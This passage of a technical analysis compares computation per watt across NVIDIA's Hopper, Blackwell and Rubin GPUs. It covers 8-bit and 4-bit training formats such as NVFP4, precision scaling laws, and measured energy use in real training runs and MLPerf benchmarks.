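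On Hopper and Blackwell, these overheads and the square rule together mean that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed at the same rated power. This holds only for the widths that the designers built circuits for. On Blackwell, 6-bit numbers run at the same speed as 8-bit ones (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), so storing a model in 6 bits saves memory but doesn't raise the peak rate.

Shorter numbers also take less energy to move, roughly in proportion to their length. An NVFP4 value takes up 4.5 bits, including its share of the 8-bit scale, and a BF16 value takes up about 3.6 times as many. At the 3 picojoules per bit assumed earlier for high-bandwidth memory, fetching a BF16 value takes 48 picojoules, compared with 13.5 for an NVFP4 value.

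Either amount is far more than the energy of one operation, so an efficient program uses each value many times after fetching it. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion FLOPs, and the two matrices together contain 134 million values. If the chip fetched each value only once, it would do 8,192 operations per value, and the 48 picojoules would come to 0.006 picojoules per operation. In practice, the arithmetic units work on small blocks of the matrices and reread values from memory elsewhere on the chip, which moves much more data but over shorter distances. Parts of a model that do little arithmetic on each value can use more energy to move data than to do the arithmetic.

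A new mode in Rubin saves energy only by moving less data. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the chip can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values shared by 512 weights, which comes to 3.125 bits per weight including the table. The arithmetic unit looks up the value and multiplies it in FP8, so the multiplication uses the same energy as in ordinary FP8, but the memory traffic for weights falls to about 40% of what FP8 would need. This is mainly useful for generating text with a trained model, when the chip often spends more time reading weights than multiplying them.

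### Where Rubin's new silicon went

Tensor Cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips, work in multiply-accumulates. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two FLOPs. The peak rate of a chip is:

peak FLOP/s = multiprocessors × multiply-accumulates per clock × 2 × clock speed

Blackwell has 160 streaming multiprocessors, each doing 4,096 BF16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. At 1.90 gigahertz, this gives 2.49 petaFLOP/s, which matches the 2.5 in the table. Tirumala and Wong list the rates per multiprocessor for Hopper and Blackwell. Rubin's rates per multiprocessor follow from its peak rates, 224 multiprocessors and clock speed of 2.38 gigahertz.

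| Multiply-accumulates per multiprocessor per clock | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 3,750 to 4,096 |
| FP8 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| 4-bit | none | 16,384 | 32,768 |

Blackwell doubled the rate per clock in both of Hopper's formats. Rubin doubled it again in FP8 and 4-bit arithmetic but left the BF16 rate roughly unchanged. NVIDIA's BF16 figure for Rubin, 4 petaFLOP/s, works out to about 3,750 per clock, slightly below Blackwell's rate. Either the company rounded the figure down or it assumes a clock speed of about 2.18 gigahertz for BF16.

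An engineering post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, attributes Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic to 1.4 times as many multiprocessors, twice the width and a clock 1.25 times as fast. These factors multiply to 3.5, which agrees with NVIDIA's rates. Without the doubled width, they would give a 1.75-fold gain in BF16, while NVIDIA's figures give 1.6. Rated power rose by a factor of 1.5 at the lower setting and 1.9 at the higher one. At the lower setting, computation per watt therefore rose by 7% in BF16 and by a factor of 2.3 in both shorter formats. At the higher setting, it fell by 17% in BF16 and rose by a factor of 1.8 in the shorter formats.

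Power is probably one reason NVIDIA did not double BF16 as well. To keep Blackwell's two-to-one ratio between FP8 and BF16, Rubin would need 8.75 petaFLOP/s in BF16. At the 0.45 picojoules per operation that the lower setting implies, this would take about 3,900 watts. The estimate is too high, because some of a chip's power doesn't depend on how much arithmetic it does, but even a much lower figure would exceed the 2,300 watts the package can draw.

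Chip area is another reason not to add BF16 circuits. By the square rule, the grid of one-bit products in a BF16 multiplier is as large as the grids in four FP8 multipliers combined. Each Rubin die is already about as large as a chipmaking tool can print, so extra BF16 circuits would have taken space from other circuits.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, and the number of products in that sum is called the K dimension. According to NVIDIA, Rubin's wider Tensor Cores process twice as much of K in each step as Blackwell's, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two. This should also save some energy, because the chip updates the running total half as often.

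Low-precision formats are also in demand. NVIDIA designed Rubin largely for inference, where 4-bit weights are already common, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Rubin still supports BF16 for training steps that need more precision. But for a buyer who trains entirely in BF16, replacing a GB200 with a Rubin barely changes the computation per watt of chip power.

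With the B300, NVIDIA had already begun to give up speed in some formats for speed in others. According to NVIDIA, its GB200 rack performs 720 × 10¹⁵ sparse operations per second on 8-bit integers and 2,880 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit floating point, which scientific simulations use. The GB300 rack performs 24 × 10¹⁵ and 100 teraFLOP/s. Both rates fell by about 97%, while the rate for dense 4-bit arithmetic rose by 50%, with no change in the number of transistors.

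Rubin reverses only part of this. NVIDIA lists 33 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, close to the H100's 34, and says the chip can reach 200 in matrix multiplication by emulating 64-bit numbers on its Tensor Cores. The 8-bit integer rate is still an eighth of the H100's. Buyers whose older models use 8-bit integers would have to convert them to floating point to benefit from the newer chip.

### Process, circuits and format

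The gain from BF16 on an H100 to NVFP4 on a Rubin splits neatly into three factors:

13.8 ≈ 1.57 × 4 × 2.19

The factor of 1.57 is the improvement in BF16 computation per watt at Rubin's lower power setting. The factor of 4 is the speedup a developer would expect from cutting 16 bits to 4 if halving the bits still doubled the speed. The factor of 2.19 is the additional speed of Rubin's widened low-precision units relative to its BF16 units. At the higher power setting, the 1.57 falls to 1.23 and the product of the three factors is 10.8.

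Going from BF16 to 4-bit arithmetic multiplies the dense peak by 4 on a B200, 6 on a B300 and 8.75 on a Rubin. The gain from the same reduction in bits has therefore grown by a factor of 2.19 in two years. That factor can be credited to either circuit design or the change of format, because the extra circuits do nothing for a developer who stays with BF16, and the shorter format would gain less without them.

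The effects of the manufacturing process and circuit design are harder to separate. Transistor counts help, because computation per watt equals computation per transistor multiplied by transistors per watt. An H100 does about 12,400 BF16 operations per second per transistor, the B200 in a GB200 does 12,000, and Rubin does 11,900. BF16 computation per transistor has therefore not risen in two generations, and the whole improvement in BF16 computation per watt comes from lower power per transistor. FP8 computation per transistor was also flat from Hopper to Blackwell, but it more than doubled with Rubin.

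Power per transistor has not closely followed changes in the manufacturing process. It fell from 8.8 nanowatts in the H100 to 5.8 in the GB200, although TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, used closely related processes for both, called 4N and 4NP. Rubin uses a new generation of process, which Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* identifies as the 3-nanometre N3P. But Rubin's power per transistor is only 7% below the GB200's at the lower power setting, and 19% above it at the higher one.

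Clock speed explains much of this. TSMC has advertised that its 3-nanometre generation uses up to 30% less power at the same speed than its 5-nanometre generation, which includes 4N, but NVIDIA also raised the clock speed. The average energy per transistor in each clock cycle, calculated as power per transistor divided by clock speed, fell by 26% from the GB200 to Rubin at 1,800 watts, and by 5% to Rubin at 2,300 watts. The 26% drop is close to the maximum reduction TSMC advertised. NVIDIA seems to have used most of the benefit to run the clock faster, and some of the package's power also goes to faster memory.

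The B300 comes closest to a controlled experiment, since it has the same process and the same 208 billion transistors as the B200. Compared with the GB200's figures, 4-bit computation per watt rose by 29%, and BF16 and FP8 computation per watt fell by 14%. The process can't have contributed to either change, but NVIDIA also added 50% more memory and doubled the speed of the exponential function, which models use to compute attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Tensor Cores.

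An H100's ordinary 32-bit units reach 67 teraFLOP/s, while its Tensor Cores reach 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16. The change in design and format together gives about 15 times as much computation per second at the same rated power. Epoch AI attributes the long-run rise in performance both to manufacturing, including higher transistor counts, and to designs specialised for AI.

The manufacturing process and all the design changes that benefit BF16 account for a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in computation per watt, and the remaining factor of almost 9 comes from shorter numbers and the circuits built for them. A finer split would require the supply voltage in each generation, the area of the Tensor Cores and the power they draw in each format. NVIDIA publishes none of these.

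### Larger claims about efficiency

NVIDIA's efficiency claims are often much larger than these ratios because they measure something other than computation per watt. The company says Rubin produces up to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per megawatt as the GB200. Dense 4-bit computation per watt rose by a factor of at most 2.3 from the GB200 to Rubin.

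Ibarra and colleagues traced the factor of 10 to a comparison with 2025 results, when the GB200's software was new, at about 150 tokens per second per user. They found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 with July 2026 software at up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at 200. The cloud company CoreWeave produced the Rubin results on a pre-production rack. At lower speeds, a server can handle more users at once and reuse each weight more often, so arithmetic matters more. The twofold gain at those speeds is close to the table's 1.8-fold gain in 4-bit arithmetic from the B300 to Rubin at its lower setting.

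NVIDIA projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Given Rubin's higher rated power, this would be 2.7 times as much training per watt at its lower power setting and 2.1 times at its higher one. The fourfold rise in work per GPU exceeds the 3.5-fold rise in dense FP8 and 4-bit rates, so if NVIDIA assumed the same format on both chips, it must expect Rubin's utilisation to be about 14% higher than the GB200's. If it compared FP8 on the GB200 with NVFP4 on Rubin, the peak rate would rise sevenfold and the projection would imply a large drop in utilisation.

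## Whether training can use 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Developers can train large language models mostly in 8-bit arithmetic with almost no loss of quality. NVIDIA has also trained models of up to 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with a small loss of quality. The gain in speed is much smaller than the increase in peak rates, because some of the arithmetic has to stay in BF16. With 10% of operations in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4, a Rubin GPU would run at most 4.9 times as fast as it does in BF16 alone, compared with 8.75 times if every operation used NVFP4.

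### What goes wrong with few bits

Most of the arithmetic in training happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications of about the same size at every training step. The forward pass uses one to multiply the inputs by the weights and make a prediction. The backward pass uses the other two to compute gradients, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. These gradients measure how a small change in each number would change the error.

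Low-precision training rounds the numbers that go into these multiplications. It keeps the main copy of the weights in 32 bits, because a 4-bit weight of 1 would round back to 1 after an update of 0.001.

A 4-bit value in NVFP4 can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Magnitudes above 6 overflow, and the chip cuts them down to 6. Those below 0.25 round to zero, which mostly affects gradients, since many of them are tiny. Rounding to the nearest value also introduces bias. It turns 1.2 into 1 every time, so if many gradients lie near 1.2, the errors add up instead of cancelling. FP8 has the same problems in a milder form, and its version with three fraction bits goes up to 448.

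### Scale factors for small blocks

Dividing numbers by a scale factor before rounding moves them into the range the format covers, and multiplying by the same factor afterwards restores their original scale. A single scale factor for a whole matrix works badly if the matrix has an outlier. Suppose the largest value in a matrix is 84, and another part of it contains 4.5, −2, 0.9 and 0.1. Mapping 84 to 6 requires a scale factor of 14. Dividing 4.5 by 14 gives 0.32, which rounds to 0.5 and becomes 7 when multiplied by 14. The other three values round to zero.

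NVFP4 gives each block of 16 values its own scale. If 4.5 is the largest value in its block, the scale is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75:

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 4.5 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Divided by 0.75 | 6 | −2.67 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 6 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.75 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The outlier of 84 now harms only the other 15 values in its own block.

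The matrix's 32-bit scale factor maps the largest block scale to 448, the top of the FP8 range. Here the largest block scale is 14, so the factor is 448 / 14 = 32, and the chip stores the scale of 0.75 as 0.75 × 32 = 24.

An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. It would round a scale of 0.75 up to 1, so a value of 4.5 would become 4. NVIDIA compared the two formats in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text. Compared with BF16, the final loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

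### Rounding, mixing and protected layers

Stochastic rounding removes the bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It has a 60% chance of rounding 1.2 to 1 and a 40% chance of rounding it to 1.5, so the average is still 1.2. A gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 a fifth of the time instead of always becoming 0. The individual errors are larger, though, so NVIDIA uses the method only for gradients. When its researchers applied stochastic rounding to the weights or activations of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, meaning the loss rose and did not recover.

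A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours. It multiplies a group of values by a matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The four-value version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value and so allows a finer scale. Transforming both matrices in a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged:

(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

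This works because H multiplied by its transpose, Hᵀ, is the identity matrix. Flipping some signs at random makes it less likely that a regular pattern of outliers will remain after the transform. NVIDIA applied the transform, in groups of 16, only to the multiplication that produces weight gradients. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, using it in either of the other two multiplications made the loss worse.

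Weights raise a further problem because the backward pass uses the transpose of their matrix. If each block is a run of 16 values along a row, the transposed matrix has different blocks and different scales, so the same weight can round to two different values. The gradients are then computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. In 2025, NVIDIA addressed this by sharing one scale across each 16-by-16 square of weights. Its later work with academic researchers went back to runs of 16. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that finer scales reduced the loss even though the two passes no longer matched exactly.

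The simplest remedy is to keep the most sensitive layers, mainly the last ones in the network, out of 4-bit arithmetic. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), the loss with the full set of remedies was 0.588% higher than with BF16. Dropping stochastic rounding raised the gap to 0.662%, dropping the Hadamard transform to 0.729%, and dropping the protection of the final layers to 0.911%.

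### Training in 8 bits

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 that 8-bit training works at large scale. It trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Most of the matrix multiplications ran in FP8, while a few sensitive operations kept their original formats (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists these operations as the embeddings, the output layer, normalisation, attention and the gates that choose which parts of the model process each token. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each run of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights.

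Hopper's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits of each running total, so small products can be lost when the chip adds them to a large sum. To reduce this error, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary 32-bit units after every 128 products.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first tested the method on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, and that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. The loss stayed within 0.25% of BF16's, according to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025). *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. This is a fair reading of the history, but developers have since replaced those methods.

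### Training in 4 bits

In its main 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit arithmetic, with 16% of the linear layers kept in BF16. The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit (FP8) run's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when the learning rate (the size of each update) fell. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise.

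Two much larger runs followed in 2026, both of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA believes the Ultra run is the largest stable 4-bit run so far. At the usual six FLOPs per active parameter per token, it took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a fifteenth of Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier model.

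| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Low-precision format | Loss above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | FP8 | under 0.25% (BF16) |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% at the end (FP8) |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% (BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% (BF16) |
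| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% (short BF16 branches) |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably too favourable. NVIDIA took the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16 and trained each branch for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second copy in BF16 from the start. In the first two branches the gap was still growing, from under 0.3% to about 0.34%, so a model trained entirely in BF16 might have been further ahead.

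The run also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. Switching to BF16 did not prevent it, which is evidence against NVFP4 as the immediate cause but doesn't rule out earlier damage from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA avoided the second divergence by going back to 15 trillion tokens and starting to lower the learning rate from there, and it shortened the planned run.

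Lost gradients also remain a problem. By the end of the Nemotron 3 Super training run, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, although the BF16 model developed a similar pattern much later.

Small tests can miss such problems. Agrusa and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 trained normally at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented the divergence. Their ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and recipes that proved weaker often looked better early on.

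### Whether low precision wastes computation

The main theoretical objection is that a model trained in few bits behaves like a smaller one, so part of the extra arithmetic only makes up for the rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and started from a standard formula for loss:

loss = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ + E

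N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding the weights, the activations and the stored attention values each causes a fractional loss.

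"Scaling Laws for Precision" assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, and looked for the precision that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. It found that 7 to 8 bits was best, whatever the budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding. This supports FP8 and casts doubt on NVFP4. On Rubin, moving from 16 to 8 bits makes arithmetic 4.4 times as fast, rather than twice as fast as the paper's formula assumes, but moving from 8 to 4 bits only doubles the speed, as in the formula.

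The fits come from integer formats and models of up to 220 million parameters, and the experiments rounded only the forward pass. Better methods also change the result. *QuEST* (2025) reports a training method for which 4 bits is better than any higher precision. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) score each method on how many effective parameters and how many effective tokens it keeps. Rounding in the forward pass mostly lowers the first score, and biased gradients in the backward pass lower the second. They conclude that 4-bit training would have been the best choice for models with the size and data of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, but this extrapolates a long way from fits on models of 30 to 200 million parameters.

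Both formulas imply that a developer can always make up for the loss with more parameters or data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the first formula has large errors at low precision and that, beyond some point, more data makes a low-precision model worse. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) add a fixed error for each pass that more data or parameters cannot remove. It comes partly from weights that flip back and forth across a rounding boundary. Their formula predicted held-out results with up to 11 times less squared error than earlier ones. They find that the best precision rises with the training budget, because as a model grows, its other avoidable loss shrinks and the fixed error becomes a larger share of the total avoidable loss.

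If Kim and colleagues are right, 4-bit training should become less attractive at frontier scale. The small gap in Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests otherwise, but the short BF16 branches are weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues tested no models above 0.9 billion parameters. A full BF16 comparison at 100 billion parameters or more would help settle the question, though few developers would pay for one.

In NVIDIA's comparison with MXFP4, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take roughly 13% more tokens, and closing a gap of 1.2% would take roughly 45% more. Longer runs would probably need a larger increase, because each additional token reduces the loss by less.

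### How BF16 arithmetic limits the speed-up

If a share *f* of the operations stays in BF16 and the rest runs *r* times as fast, the whole run speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ r)

For NVFP4 on Rubin, *r* is 8.75, so with 10% of operations in BF16 the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 8.75) = 4.9. The chip spends almost half its time on the BF16 operations. Even if 4-bit arithmetic took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 10.

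| Share of operations in BF16 | GB200 (r = 4) | GB300 (r = 6) | Rubin (r = 8.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.75 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

If a chip draws the same power in every format, its computation per watt rises by the same factor as its speed. The 14-fold gain from BF16 on an H100 to NVFP4 on Rubin then falls to just under 8-fold when 10% of operations stay in BF16. A developer who already trains in FP8 on H100s, also with 10% of operations in BF16, would get 4.3 times as much computation per watt.

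The BF16 share in NVIDIA's published runs is probably above 10%. Both Nemotron models kept the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention layers and several other parts. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) tried to move attention to NVFP4 as well, but had to keep three of the multiplications in BF16 because they were too sensitive to rounding. The BF16 share could be somewhat lower, since NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model remained stable with only the last four of its 62 blocks in BF16.

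Using FP8 for the protected layers would help much more. NVIDIA says either format should work for them. On Rubin, a run with 10% of its operations in FP8 and 90% in NVFP4 would be 8 times as fast as one in BF16. Developers have a strong reason to test this because Rubin is slow in BF16.

NVIDIA closed the loss gap with the FP8 run by switching its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training. By the same formula, this would cut the speed-up on Rubin from 4.9 to 2.9. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and would leave a speed-up of 4.0. With Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA tried a late switch to an 8-bit format, which improved the loss but not the test scores, so it finished the run in NVFP4.

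All these speed-ups assume that the chip does nothing but multiply matrices at its peak rate. In practice it also has to convert numbers between formats, which can cancel much of the gain, according to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and that the whole run was only about 20% faster than with BF16. On a GB200 or GB300, the formula gives that result if nearly 80% of the original running time did not speed up.

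Larger models should do better, because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications. For this model, the extra speed would allow training on about 20% more tokens in the same time, enough to offset a loss gap of about 0.6% at the rate from NVIDIA's comparison. With a larger gap, BF16 would have been the better use of the same hardware.

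## Power and energy measured in real training runs

Real training runs do much less arithmetic per joule than rated figures imply. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s in 2024 achieved about a third of the chip's rated BF16 efficiency. For Blackwell and Rubin, companies have published many training times but hardly any energy measurements, so the chips' efficiency in training is still mostly estimated. The available results suggest smaller gains per watt than the rated figures do.

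### From rated to achieved efficiency

Achieved FLOP per joule is the useful model arithmetic that a run completes, divided by the electricity it uses. It differs from the rated figure in two ways:

achieved FLOP per joule = rated FLOP per joule × utilisation ÷ draw share

The draw share is the hardware's average power during the run divided by its rated power. The H100 is rated at 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in BF16. At 40% utilisation and 80% of rated power, it would achieve 1.41 × 10¹² × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.71 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A low draw share raises this figure, but rarely enough to make up for low utilisation, because a chip still uses power while waiting for data.

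By Meta's figures, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, the calculation is:

- energy = 30.8 million hours × 700 W = 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or 7.8 × 10¹³ joules
- achieved efficiency = 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 7.8 × 10¹³ = 4.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule

This is 35% of the rated BF16 figure. The calculation assumes full rated power, so the whole gap comes from utilisation. Each GPU averaged 343 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, out of a peak of 989.

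However, the 700 watts is the chip's rating, not a measurement. The GPUs may have drawn less on average, and the calculation leaves out the power used by the processors, memory and fans in the same servers.

### What H100 servers draw

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyses power measurements from nine training jobs, some for language models and some for image classifiers. The jobs ran on servers with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts each. Some measurements came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, taken every five minutes. The rest came from runs on up to 64 servers at the company Sustainable Metal Cloud, taken about every two seconds.

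The busiest job averaged 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rated power. The highest single reading was 8.76 kilowatts. Even a stress test that ran the GPUs and CPUs at full load drew only 8.4 kilowatts, and an idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts. The least demanding job, an image classifier that trained in small batches and kept the GPUs only 36% busy, averaged 4.6 kilowatts.

The team then fitted a formula in which a server's power rises from its idle level and levels off as the arithmetic in each training step increases. The formula's estimates of energy use were wrong by 11.4% on average. Multiplying running time by the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%, and the estimates were always too high. Using only the rated power of the eight GPUs, 5.6 kilowatts, gave an average error of 27%, and the estimates were mostly too low. On four jobs not used in the fitting, the formula's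 error was 5.4%.

Meta used the GPU-only method in its carbon estimates for Llama models, according to Newkirk and colleagues. For a large language model, the formula from Newkirk and colleagues predicts about 7.3 kilowatts per server, or 910 watts per GPU. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 28 gigawatt-hours, and its achieved efficiency would fall to 3.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule for the whole server. The server's full rating would give 39 gigawatt-hours and 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The 28 gigawatt-hour estimate is probably the best of the three, but it extrapolates from runs on at most 512 GPUs to a much larger cluster.

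### Energy in the MLPerf benchmarks

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. Companies can add power measurements to their results, but few do. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes the method for taking these measurements.

The Sustainable Metal Cloud data came from one of these submissions, in 2024. Firmus' *Global leadership* explains that the meters were on the racks' power shelves, as far upstream as possible. The submission included the same job on three cluster sizes, which shows how energy use changes with scale. The job was fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, or training the existing model further on a specific task.

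| H100 servers | Time | Average power per server | IT energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 6.78 kW | 3.39 kWh |
| 8 | 5 minutes | 7.73 kW | 5.43 kWh |
| 64 | 2 minutes | 5.91 kW | 12.10 kWh |

With 64 times as many servers, the job finished about 17 times as fast and used 3.6 times as much energy. Power per server fell by 13%, because the GPUs spent more time waiting for one another, but the useful work per server fell by much more. Larger batches may also have increased energy use, since they can require more examples to reach the same accuracy.

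Such a small job is an extreme case. On a benchmark based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same number of servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts each, close to the highest average in the study. Newer systems can also scale well on large models. In MLPerf results from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) increased the number of Rubin GPUs training DeepSeek-V3 from 256 to 1,024 and kept 97% of the ideal speed-up. If power per GPU stayed the same, the larger cluster used about 3% more energy.

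Published energy figures for Blackwell are scarce. MLCommons (2025) reported the first power results from Lenovo in a round with 201 performance results. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, no other company had submitted any, and fine-tuning a language model on two Blackwell GPUs used 6.11 gigajoules (1,698 kilowatt-hours).

That number is almost certainly wrong. A server drawing 3 kilowatts would take more than three weeks to use that much energy, and the H100 server finished its fine-tuning job in half an hour. If the unit should have been megajoules, the total would be 1.7 kilowatt-hours, half of what the H100 server used. That is plausible for a newer chip, but the correction is a guess, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of Blackwell's efficiency.

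Meta has published power data from a much larger Blackwell system, a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports that the GB200 has twice the H100's performance per watt, and attributes this to its faster arithmetic, its network bandwidth and the larger group of GPUs that NVLink connects. The paper also reports that readings from the racks' power supplies are consistently higher than the power the racks use, so energy figures from a server's own power supplies may be too high. Meta corrects the readings with sensors on the electrical panels upstream.

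### Training speed per rated watt

Without energy measurements, the best available check is to divide the gain in training speed by the increase in rated power, as the table does for NVIDIA's MLPerf results.

| Comparison, per GPU | Benchmark | Gain in speed | Gain per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 over Hopper | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Rubin at 1,800 W over GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
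| Rubin at 1,800 W over GB300 | six others | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Rubin at 2,300 W over GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Rubin at 2,300 W over GB300 | six others | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 0.9 to 1.0 times |

The gain NVIDIA measured for the GB200 on 512 GPUs is considerably smaller per watt than Meta's factor of two. However, Meta compared whole systems, and a GB200 may draw less than its full 1,200 watts.

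Rubin's results are weaker than its specifications suggest. Its dense peak is 3.5 times the GB300's in FP8 and 2.3 times in 4-bit arithmetic, but it trained DeepSeek-V3 only 1.9 times as fast as the same number of GB300s (4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03). On the other six benchmarks, Rubin at its higher power setting would do slightly less training per rated watt than the GB300. DeepSeek-V3 is the better guide to frontier training, because the other six include an image generator and a recommendation system and ran on only 64 to 128 GPUs. Rubin's results will probably improve, since its software is new.

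### What a power cap costs

Operators can trade some training speed for lower power. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, using 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s. They capped each GPU's power at between 200 and 700 watts and recorded its power draw and training speed. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost, then averaged the result over all the limits.

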